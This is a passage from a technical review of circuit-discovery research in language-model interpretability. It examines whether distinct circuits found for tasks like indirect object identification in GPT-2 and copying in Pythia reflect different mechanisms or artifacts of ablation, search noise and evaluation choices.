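The other discovery methods don't allow a penalty of this kind, so Chen and colleagues looked for changes that should not affect the result. For ACDC, they changed the order in which it tests the heads within a layer, since the heads are numbered arbitrarily. With resampling, the circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy. All the runs shared 174 edges, about half the average circuit. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and shared only 302.

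A greedy method would be expected to produce this kind of variation in a model with some redundancy, because the order in which it tests edges determines which of two interchangeable edges survives. Half of the circuit depended on that order, but the other half never changed, which is evidence for a core that is stable under resampling.

In the EAP experiment, only the names in the IOI prompts changed, so the task stayed the same, but the circuits EAP found overlapped less as they grew. These circuits also did the task relatively poorly. Two inaccurate estimates of the same circuit could differ as much as estimates of two different circuits, so the low overlap is better evidence of EAP's inaccuracy than of a second circuit in GPT-2.

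Edge Pruning gave the most interesting result because the overlap depended on what the circuit had to reproduce. The original method minimises the KL divergence from the full model over the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues compared it with a version that only rewards the task's right answer:

| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
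| IOI | right answer | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI | full distribution | 0.340 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Docstring | right answer | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Docstring | full distribution | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, requiring circuits to match the model's full output distribution raised the lowest overlap between them more than fivefold. Circuit size doesn't explain the increase, because the overlap expected by chance is below 1% both with and without this requirement.

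Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the distribution forces circuits to keep edges for general language processing, which increase the overlap between circuits but have little to do with the task. Alternatively, preferring Mary to John may be such a loose requirement that many sets of edges meet it, while a stricter requirement rules out most of them. Both effects could be present. Requiring circuits to match the model's exact preference between the two names, while ignoring every other word, could separate the two effects. If the overlap stayed high, the extra agreement would concern the task itself. Either way, the number of different circuits for IOI depends heavily on how the task is defined.

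### Why the rest of the model fails without circuit A

Circuits A and B each passed both the accuracy test and the complement test. The model's accuracy fell to 46.2% with A removed and to 45.8% with B removed, both slightly worse than guessing. These results would usually be taken to mean that each circuit contains everything the model needs for the task.

These results are hard to reconcile. B can do the task perfectly by itself. A and B share only 96 edges, so the complement of A still contains the other 1,193 edges of B (93% of them), along with about 30,000 others. Yet the model can't do the task with that complement.

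One possible reason is that the 96 shared edges are essential to the task, so removing A also breaks B. The other is that B's remaining edges could still do the task alone, but the rest of the model interferes with them. DiscoGP might encourage this interference, since its completeness term rewards any choice of A whose complement performs at chance.

Both explanations weaken the claim that the model contains two independent mechanisms. If the shared edges are essential, A and B are partly the same mechanism. If the other edges interfere, B works only when those edges are turned off, which never happens in the ordinary model. Two separate, undisturbed mechanisms would behave like the two heads in the earlier example, where removing either head leaves the other to do the task, so both fail the complement test.

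Running B without the 96 shared edges, and the complement of A with those edges restored, would help answer the question. Chen and colleagues report neither run, but another of their experiments comes close to answering it.

### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues took the 11 edges common to all twenty IOI circuits and ran them alone. They still got more than 90% of prompts right. An exhaustive search among these 11 then found three edges that reach 86.7%:

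1. from the input embedding to the first MLP block
2. from the first MLP block to the value input of head 10.7
3. from head 10.7 to the output

Removing these three edges from the circuits in the longer search reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, about the same as guessing, even though each circuit still had hundreds of edges. So the three shared edges were essential to circuits that otherwise had little in common. If A and B also contain them, which is likely but not certain, that is enough to explain why the complement of A fails.

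The low overlaps may therefore overstate how much the circuits differ, because the overlap measure counts every edge equally. If 11 edges account for most of the accuracy and are in all twenty circuits, the circuits can share nearly all the edges that matter and still have an overlap close to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra edges may be noise that contributes nothing to the function. The remaining 900 or so edges presumably raise the accuracy from about 90% to nearly 100%, but the search evidently kept far more edges than a rough solution requires.

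Chen and colleagues draw a different conclusion, which is that even the three-edge core has no indispensable part. They removed its edges from the otherwise intact model and measured accuracy:

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The full model can do without any one of these edges, but the three-edge circuit cannot, because its edges form a single chain from input to output. Cutting any of them would prevent the answer from depending on the prompt.

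The other results in the table are strange. An accuracy of 31% is well below chance. Without these edges, the model picks the wrong name about two times in three rather than choosing at random, which supports the idea that other edges interfere. The result for the second and third edges is especially hard to explain. With the third edge removed, head 10.7 can affect the output only through the MLP blocks in layers 10 and 11 and the heads in layer 11. Also removing one of the head's many value inputs should make little difference, but accuracy falls from 99.8% to 31.6%. Either those last layers are very sensitive to a small change, or the measurement was faulty.

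### How a negative name mover could get the right answer

Head 10.7 is a surprising choice for a circuit that is supposed to produce "Mary", because Wang and colleagues classified it as one of the two negative name movers, which work against the right answer in the intact model.

*Copy Suppression* studies this same head. It passes tokens through the first MLP block and then through the head's value and output weights, the same path as in the three-edge circuit. It reports that for 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most when it attends to that token.

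This suggests how the three-edge circuit might work. The circuit leaves out the query and key inputs of head 10.7, and zero ablation makes each of them the same at every position. Every position then matches equally well, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt and suppresses each word roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. John occurs twice and Mary once, so John's logit falls further and Mary's ends up higher.

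The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens. Suppose that full attention to a name would lower that name's logit by 7. If the head attends equally to all 14 tokens, each occurrence of a name lowers its logit by 0.5, so Mary loses 0.5 and John loses 1. The order of the names doesn't matter, so the method would work on both ABBA and BABA prompts. It would fail when the head suppresses the correct name more than twice as strongly per occurrence as the repeated one, which could account for some of the 13% of prompts that the circuit gets wrong.

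This account is inferred from the wiring, not measured, but it would be easy to check. If a passage mentions Mary three times and John once before "John gave a drink to", John occurs twice in total, so the three-edge circuit should pick John. The attention pattern of head 10.7 inside the circuit should also be flat.

If the account is right, the circuit does not describe how GPT-2 does the task. In the intact model, head 10.7 is directed to "Mary" and makes that name less likely. The three-edge circuit gets the right answer from the same head only because ablation has removed what directs it to "Mary". The circuit would also be a poor language model even on these prompts, since it lowers the scores of both names and the task only compares them with each other.

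This possibility also matters for the larger circuits. All twenty contain these three edges and lose nearly all their accuracy when the edges are removed. The other edges in these circuits may add inputs that direct the head in a more normal way, but all twenty circuits could also be extensions of one trick that zero ablation makes possible.

### Forbidding the three edges

Chen and colleagues also ran DiscoGP with the three edges forbidden from the start. It found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate on the usual mixture of ABBA and BABA prompts. This is the paper's strongest sign that working circuits can't be found just anywhere in the model, at least by this method and with zero ablation.

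They then split the task by name order into ABBA and BABA prompts and searched for a circuit on each half. DiscoGP again found what they describe as highly functional circuits without the three edges for both halves, each with less than 3.5% of the graph. They conclude that the core looks indispensable only because researchers treat IOI as a single task.

The split makes the task much easier, however, because a circuit for one name order can ignore which name is repeated and copy the name from a fixed position. The experiment would show that the three edges are dispensable for IOI only if the ABBA circuit also worked on BABA prompts. Without that test, it may only have replaced IOI with two simpler tasks.

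### When ablated parts cancel out

A circuit can succeed without following the model's normal computation by using a trick like the one suspected in head 10.7. A more general worry is that when thousands of edges are removed at once, their effects may cancel. In a large graph, a search that can choose which parts to ablate could then make a tiny circuit produce almost any output.

Suppose five components contribute +5, −4, +3, −2 and +1 to the logit difference, for a total of 3. The +3 component alone matches the full model exactly, because the other four add up to zero, so it scores perfectly on faithfulness and size. But the model's answer depends at least as much on the +5 and −4 components. Removing only the +5 component would change the total from 3 to −2.

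Different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same total by coincidence. This would be unlikely with five components, but 32,491 edges have so many subsets that a search guided by gradients will almost certainly find some that do. Chen and colleagues' theoretical explanation for having several circuits depends on such sets. These coincidences also produce circuits that match the model's answer without being how the model computes it.

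In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) criticize the usual test because it would classify two parts that cancel each other as unimportant. They classify both as important, because they require the output to be preserved under every combination of removals, not just the removal of everything at once.

The usual test also changes the inputs that a circuit's components receive, so their activations may mean something different than they do in the full model. Chen and colleagues say that A and B are both present and active while the model runs normally, unlike backups that respond to an ablation. But they observed each circuit with more than 96% of the model's edges set to zero.

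### Tests on weight-sparse models

Experiments on models with very few connections provide direct evidence of this. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero. On simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar training loss. In 2026, a researcher repeated the work on small models trained on simple stories. The circuits were again small in most cases and looked easy to interpret, but four tests cast doubt on them.

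The first experiment used a nonsense task. In the normal version, the model completes "when Rita went home," with "she", and uses "he" for a male name. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, which no model would have learned from ordinary text. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and similarly small units) that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the search finds real behaviour more easily than invented behaviour. But finding a 30-node circuit with high accuracy evidently doesn't prove that the model ever performed the computation.

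In the second test, the researcher compared attention patterns. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last word to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, because the circuit had kept none of the head's query or key nodes. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. This is the same kind of shortcut suspected in head 10.7, but here the researcher observed it.

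Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Anyone who worked out the algorithm from the circuit's activations would have described something the model does not do.

The fourth test is the most relevant to the search for second circuits. It used a simplified version of IOI, with prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should complete with "him" for Leo. The two people had opposite genders in every prompt used for the search, so a circuit could answer correctly either by tracking the first person's gender, as intended, or by giving the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 89% of these prompts. It was also right on 81% of prompts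 with two people of the same gender, where the second rule gives the wrong answer, so it could not have been relying on that rule.

The researcher ran the search 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. By the usual scores, these were all good circuits for the task. But many of them scored close to zero on same-gender prompts because they implemented the wrong rule, while others implemented the right one. A few new prompts were enough to show that some of the circuits could not be what the model was doing.

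The researcher also found that LayerNorm, the rescaling step behind some self-repair, helps small circuits. A small circuit writes little to the residual stream, so the rescaling magnifies whatever remains. When the scale was fixed at its value from the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scale also made circuits generalise better to same-gender prompts in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

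These results count against the method of extracting circuits, not against training models with sparse weights. The models were also tiny, and their circuits consist of nodes, whereas Chen and colleagues selected edges in a model with ordinary weights. Both searches reward a small circuit for producing the right answer, without checking whether its parts behave as they do in the full model.

### Removing only some of the rest

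Bushnaq and colleagues' remedy is to ablate to varying degrees and in different combinations. They developed it for a method that splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces and estimates the importance $g$ of each piece, from 0 to 1, for every token. They then multiply each piece by a number between $g$ and 1, which should hardly change the model's output. A piece with $g = 1$ stays as it is, while one with $g = 0$ can be anywhere from absent to fully present.

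There are far too many combinations to try them all, so they train with some chosen at random and others found by an adversary, which uses gradients to search for the combination that does the most damage.

The same idea would work for a circuit. An experimenter could leave each edge outside the circuit at a random strength, or restore a random half of them, instead of ablating them all completely. In the example with five components, the +3 circuit would fail as soon as the experimenter restored the −4 component without the +5 one. The two heads that can each do a task alone would both pass, because restoring one does not interfere with the other. Partial ablation could therefore distinguish real alternatives from circuits that depend on components cancelling out, which full ablation cannot do.

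A and B each get every prompt right on their own, and so does the full model. The published results don't show whether accuracy would hold between these two ends of the range. There is some reason to doubt that it would for B, because the 46.2% for the complement of A shows that almost all of B's edges can be present without determining the answer.

It is less clear how much disturbance a circuit should withstand. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their own decomposition of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, by which point the outputs were unrelated to the original model's. They don't consider complete robustness desirable, and in this evaluation the adversary had to choose one set of disturbances for a whole batch of text. Without such a limit, an adversary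 can break even a faithful circuit by fitting random noise to each input. Random partial ablation is a milder test and needs no adversary, so it is the more practical first check on a second circuit.

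## Repeating the discovery: whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Running an ordinary discovery method again on new prompts usually returns a somewhat different set of edges, so a researcher can get a second circuit even without the penalty on overlap that Chen and colleagues used. The difference may come from noise in the method, from a choice between interchangeable routes through the model, or from different prompts triggering different computations. Two large 2026 studies of this question reach opposite conclusions.

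### New prompts, same method

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate from a sample of prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of ablating each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. EAP's estimates of the same effects were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

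Discovery methods reduce the effect of this variation by averaging the scores over many prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, and an average over 1,000 has one of about 3%. Errors of that size make no difference to the strongest edges, but they affect which edges close to the cut-off enter the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues then reran EAP-IG on changed data in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives averages over models and tasks:

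| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts, resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts did more harm than replacing them with paraphrases. This may be partly because sampling with replacement leaves only about 63% of the distinct prompts in each sample. The paraphrasing row also leaves out subject–verb agreement, a task on which the circuits did badly, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the others.

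The team also tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and ablation in the instruction-tuned Llama, which gave circuits of 3 to 33 edges. On IOI, one nine-edge circuit shared only one edge with the six-edge median circuit. But all seven IOI circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them don't show that the model has several ways of doing the task.

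Some of the noise is avoidable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of it to a flaw in EAP-IG, which averages the output's slope over the blend between two prompts and multiplies that average by the total change in an edge's activation. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the blend, where the slope is 5, and from 1 to 10 in the second half, where the slope is 1. The true effect is 5 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 14, but EAP-IG gives 3 × 10 = 30 and would rank this edge above one correctly scored at 20. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in activation during that step and gets 14.

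Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts per task and ran CEAP and EAP-IG on each set, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Across sets, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and sometimes more, at similar faithfulness. At least part of the variation between circuits therefore comes from the estimate rather than the model.

Larger models can also give stable circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* ran discovery on three samples in GPT-2 and in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 and reached the same faithfulness at the same size.

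Sometimes a change in a circuit's edges does not matter for a researcher's purpose. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a way to turn circuits in Gemma-2-2B into steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Sycophancy circuits found on two samples overlapped by 0.58, but the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The method averages over many parts of the circuit, so it depends little on any one edge.

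### Different wordings of one task

Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find because nobody can list all the templates. Training models with sparse weights did not clearly solve the problem.

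Rai and colleagues added a test that overlap cannot replace: they ran each circuit on the other wording. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words while keeping the rule the same. An IOI variant might have three people instead of two. They found a circuit with 5% of the edges for each variant, in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and compared pairs of variants within each model:

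| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A circuit fails to transfer here if it scores lower than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain, so some failures may be mild, but others are severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the object in the first box mentioned had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth box. The box task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

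Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous evidence of different mechanisms, because the circuit for the harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs, plus more. This seems to happen with sums of three numbers and sums of two. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are better evidence. Edge overlap would not have been a good way to find these pairs. Their median overlap was 0.45, only a little lower than the median for pairs with two-way transfer (0.54) or one-way transfer (0.55).

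Rai and colleagues suggest clustering the prompts by which edges score highly on each, then finding one circuit per cluster. For the seven pairs, the clusters mostly separated the two variants without using labels. In four pairs, the cluster circuits were clearly faithful to different variants. Random groupings showed some such separation in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so it seems to detect only the clearest differences.

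### Parts that recur for every task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested whether a component that appears on nearly every prompt for a task is part of the task's mechanism. They used six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of components by EAP-IG score as that prompt's circuit. They then built a consensus circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The consensus circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit.

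However, the same components also appeared in the circuits for other tasks. Removing a task's own consensus circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Addition was the main exception. Removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

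Circuits made of individual neurons showed the reverse pattern. Removing a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's, but the consensus covered only 3.9% of a single prompt's circuit. So whether a circuit looks stable or specific depends on the size of its parts.

Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with RelP, another gradient-based method. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did, which makes it hard to infer that two different circuits perform different computations.

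### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues designed an experiment that kept the task fixed while allowing the circuits to differ. They used the copying task from their ACDC threshold sweep. In this task, the model has to repeat the word that followed a sequence of five random words. Copying works the same way for rare and common words, but models handle rare words differently in other respects. The team therefore sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data, with band centres ranging from about 2 to 100 occurrences per million. Each band had 703 lower-case words with matching lengths. A control condition mixed the bands in natural proportions.

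They ran ACDC on three fresh samples from each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of words.

At first the circuits looked specialised. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in every model, though only by 0.013 to 0.032. Rare-word circuits were larger in the four models above 70 million parameters. In Pythia-1.4b, these circuits had 92% accuracy on common words, while common-word circuits had only 72% on rare ones.

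To find out whether this was real specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They added a band's own edges to this core and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the ratio

$$\text{TE} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band's own words}}$$

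In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, which is a TE of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010. The lowest TE was 81%, in Pythia-70m, which can barely do the task.

The name "band-specific edges" probably overstates what this test measures. In all five models, the gain on the band's own words equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. The added edges therefore seem to include every edge in the circuit outside the core, even those that two or three other bands share. In a separate comparison, edges found in only one condition contributed almost nothing. The test still counts against specialisation, because a circuit found on one kind of word works nearly as well on another. It is weaker evidence about the few edges that are unique to a band.

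The small advantage on a circuit's own band, 0.016 to 0.029, disappeared under zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues take this as a sign that resampling produced the advantage. But in the three largest models, accuracy under zero ablation was so low that there was little left to compare. Under mean ablation, those models had a larger advantage, 0.05 to 0.07, but it varied too much to be statistically significant.

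The edges that most of the circuits share give clearer evidence. The universal core does only part of the task, with an accuracy of about 0.12 in Pythia-1.4b. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. Edges chosen by majority vote would be unlikely to work this well if the conditions used unrelated mechanisms.

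In the larger models, both kinds of head that make up the induction circuit are also more common in the core than elsewhere. In Pythia-1.4b, the core includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer.

Circuits found from different samples of the same band also varied a great deal. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet across the five models, a circuit tested on another sample's prompts kept between 99% and 102% of its accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits share one mechanism, and that ACDC picks from a large set of circuits that do the same thing.

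A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. TE was 94–99%, and the edges shared by most conditions kept essentially all of the circuits' accuracy. Rare-word circuits were not systematically larger, so that part of the copying result does not seem to generalize.

### Keeping the chosen edges or the whole component

The core's low accuracy depends on whether the circuit is evaluated by edge or by source, which many studies don't state explicitly. Suppose a head has 100 outgoing edges and a circuit includes three of them. Edge-level evaluation lets the head's normal output through those three edges and replaces what the other 97 carry. Source-level evaluation lets the normal output through all 100, because the head belongs to the circuit.

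Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the universal core's accuracy ranged across models from 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap between the two levels grew from 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m to 85 in Pythia-1.4b, the largest model. A fragment of that model that can hardly copy therefore appears to be a nearly perfect circuit when tested at source level.

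The 85 points apply to the core, not to a typical finished circuit. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4b already average 88% accuracy at edge level, compared with 98% for the model, so source-level evaluation can inflate their accuracy much less. The effect can also go in the opposite direction. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored higher when they replaced individual edges than when they replaced whole heads.

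For comparing circuits, though, edge-level evaluation is clearly better. Two circuits can have the same heads but different connections, and source-level evaluation removes this difference by restoring all the connections of both.

### Interchange tests and a model with two rules

Circuits that succeed on each other's prompts might still represent words differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by copying the residual stream at the final position from the run on one prompt into the run on another. A swap succeeds if the model then gives the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, swaps between bands succeeded at least 94% of the time, a rate that differed by at most 0.4 percentage points from the rate for swaps within a band.

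This result is weaker than it looks, because the reported rates come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By then the model has mostly finished its computation, so the swap may only transfer a completed answer. Two quite different mechanisms would pass this test if they represented their answers in the same form. The swaps show that the bands share an output format, at least late in the model, but not that they share the earlier steps.

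These tests might also have been unable to find a difference even where one exists, so the team trained small four-layer transformers to follow two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table of word pairs.

Seven of ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the team ablated the attention heads in the last three layers and then the MLP blocks in the same layers. In six models, ablating the heads impaired only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks impaired only the table. The team then used the same procedure on these six as on the Pythia models.

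The results differed greatly from those for word frequency. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. TE between the rules was −0.06, so one rule's extra edges did not help with the other. The procedure can evidently detect two mechanisms when they use different kinds of components and give different answers. Two mechanisms that follow the same rule would be harder to tell apart, and the control does not include that case.

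### The same analysis in 15,840 versions

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) starts from the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of the system. If a provider used a circuit for this, a second analyst using the same tool with other reasonable settings should be able to file a compatible statement.

Mahale tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small. He crossed seven scoring objectives, seven kinds of ablation, up to four kinds of corrupted prompt, four evaluation measures, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds. Every option came from a published implementation, and he preregistered the plan. One objective crashed the software, which left 15,840 versions of the analysis. Of these, 7,561 gave a circuit and 8,279 found none that met the threshold.

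A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour sits (early, middle or late layers) and how concentrated it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is how often two circuits picked at random from the pool lead to statements that don't match:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of circuits and $n_c$ is the number that lead to statement $c$. The flip rate was 73.2%. Of the circuits, 41.1% led to the most common statement, "early layers, distributed", and 28.5% led to the next, "late layers, sparse". The flip rate was still 59.4% when the evaluation measure, the most influential choice, was held fixed.

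Mahale proposes a criterion for when such evidence is acceptable to file. If $\pi^*$ is the share of versions that give the most common statement and $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of disagreement, the evidence qualifies when $\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$. Even a tolerance of 20% would require 80% agreement, about twice what he found. One advantage is that a regulator does not need to decide which settings are right. But $\pi^*$ depends on which settings are included, so a provider could raise it by adding near-duplicates of a favourable one.

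Mahale acknowledges that circuit size accounts for much of the 73.2%. When he left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.1%.

His comparison with random circuits also reversed when size was held fixed. Over all sizes, random circuits matched to the discovered ones in size had a flip rate of 67.7%, so the discovered circuits looked less stable than chance. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component and always gives the same statement. At fixed size, and with the size term left in the statement, discovered circuits had a flip rate of 27.5% and random ones 42.3%, so the discovered circuits do carry information.

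The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. We can learn very little from this number, because the circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1%. Mahale's counts at each size imply that 47% of all pairs could not share more than 4% of their edges, whatever edges they contained. A median close to 4% would therefore be nearly unavoidable even if every small circuit were part of every larger one.

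### What a kappa of 0.015 means

Mahale knew of the argument that different circuits may do the same thing, and he answers it with Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how often two circuits agree about which prompts they get right, beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of mistakes were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but their kappa was 0.015. He concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and that the instability is "not one mechanism described in different words".

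For many of the circuits, a low kappa can be explained more simply by their inability to do the task. A third of them (2,492 out of 7,561) have just 10 edges, the smallest size, where accuracy is about 51%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Two circuits that can't do the task wouldn't be expected to succeed on the same prompts, so their disagreement is not evidence about how GPT-2 does it.

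These circuits were probably included because of the selection rule. Of the circuits kept, 52% had qualified on comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit. This measure rejected 0.3% of versions, whereas sufficiency, which tests what a circuit can do alone, rejected 78%. Removing a few edges can do great damage even if those edges are useless alone, as with GPT-2's first MLP block on IOI.

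The tiny circuits also produce most of the flips that remain at fixed size. When the statement includes size, Mahale's figures for each size imply that 87% of the conflicting pairs consist of two 10-edge circuits. There were no conflicts at 5,000 and 10,000 edges, but at 1,000 and 2,000 edges, or 3–6% of the graph, more than half of the pairs still gave different statements. Those 692 circuits are about as large as many published ones and are a better test of his claim than the tiny circuits.

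Kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reached 95%. But when accuracy is that high, kappa is weak evidence about mechanisms. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts, with unrelated mistakes, agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them and have a kappa of 0. If one circuit is right on every prompt and the other on 99%, they agree on 99%, and kappa is still 0. At such accuracies, kappa depends entirely on whether the circuits make their few mistakes on the same prompts. Two circuits could easily share the mechanism that gets most prompts right but fail on different prompts because they lack different minor edges.

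Bayat Makou and colleagues also report high agreement with low kappa. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15–0.27 for circuits from different bands. If low kappa implied different mechanisms, circuits found on the same kind of words would differ more than circuits found on different kinds, which makes little sense.

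How the prompts were paired could explain this pattern. Same-band circuits come from different samples, each with its own test prompts. If the comparison matched the first prompt in one test set with the first in another, kappa would be near zero however similar the circuits were. Mahale used the same measures, and his five seeds also select different prompts, so the problem may affect about four-fifths of his pairs. Running every circuit on the same prompts would rule out this problem.

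### Which conclusion the evidence supports

Mahale's results show convincingly that two analysts who make different but defensible choices can file contradictory statements, and that fixing one of those choices does not prevent this. The results do not show that the circuits behind the statements are different mechanisms, because many of the circuits can't do the task and he did not screen them out.

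His statements can also conflict when the mechanism is the same. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit spans the earliest to the last layers. One method might keep more of its early edges and another more of its late ones, so the same computation could be described as "early layers" in one case and "late layers" in the other. The versions of the analysis also don't all test the same thing, since the kind of ablation partly determines what a circuit has to do.

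Bayat Makou and colleagues have better evidence about mechanisms than Chen and colleagues, because they started with circuits that work and tried each one on the others' prompts. Their circuits are also much more alike, with an average overlap between frequency bands of 0.37 to 0.76, compared with 0.04 for the two IOI circuits from Chen and colleagues' deliberate search. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words and kept ACDC and its threshold fixed, so they were mostly comparing variations on one circuit. The EAP-IG circuits also showed no consistent specialisation by frequency, but they were much less accurate than the ACDC circuits at the same size.

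The tests also can't rule out two mechanisms that follow the same rule. A model could copy by matching only the last word before the gap or by matching all five words. Either method would work for rare and common words, so circuits for both would pass every transfer test. A prompt that repeats the last word after four other words would distinguish the two methods, because they would copy different words. The shared copying heads are a reason to expect a single mechanism, but accuracy on the original prompts could not establish it.

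## Theorems on smallest circuits and on the existence of several

An experiment can show that one or more circuits work, but it can't show that no smaller circuit exists, and it gives little idea of how many working circuits the search missed. Some researchers have tried to answer these questions with proofs.

### Irreducible circuits and smallest circuits

Suppose components A, B and C add 2, 1 and 1 to the logit difference on a task, and a circuit passes the test if its total is at least 2. The circuit {B, C} passes, and would fail if either component were removed. The circuit {A} also passes, with only one component. Computer scientists call both circuits minimal, because no smaller circuit inside either one passes. Only {A} is minimum, which means that no smaller circuit anywhere in the network passes.

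A search that deletes one part at a time can end at either circuit. If it tests A first, it deletes A, because B and C still add up to 2, and then it has to keep both B and C. If it tests B first, it deletes B and C and keeps A. A researcher can show that {B, C} is irreducible by testing only the circuits inside it, but showing that a circuit is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller circuit in the network.

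### How hard the smallest circuit is to find

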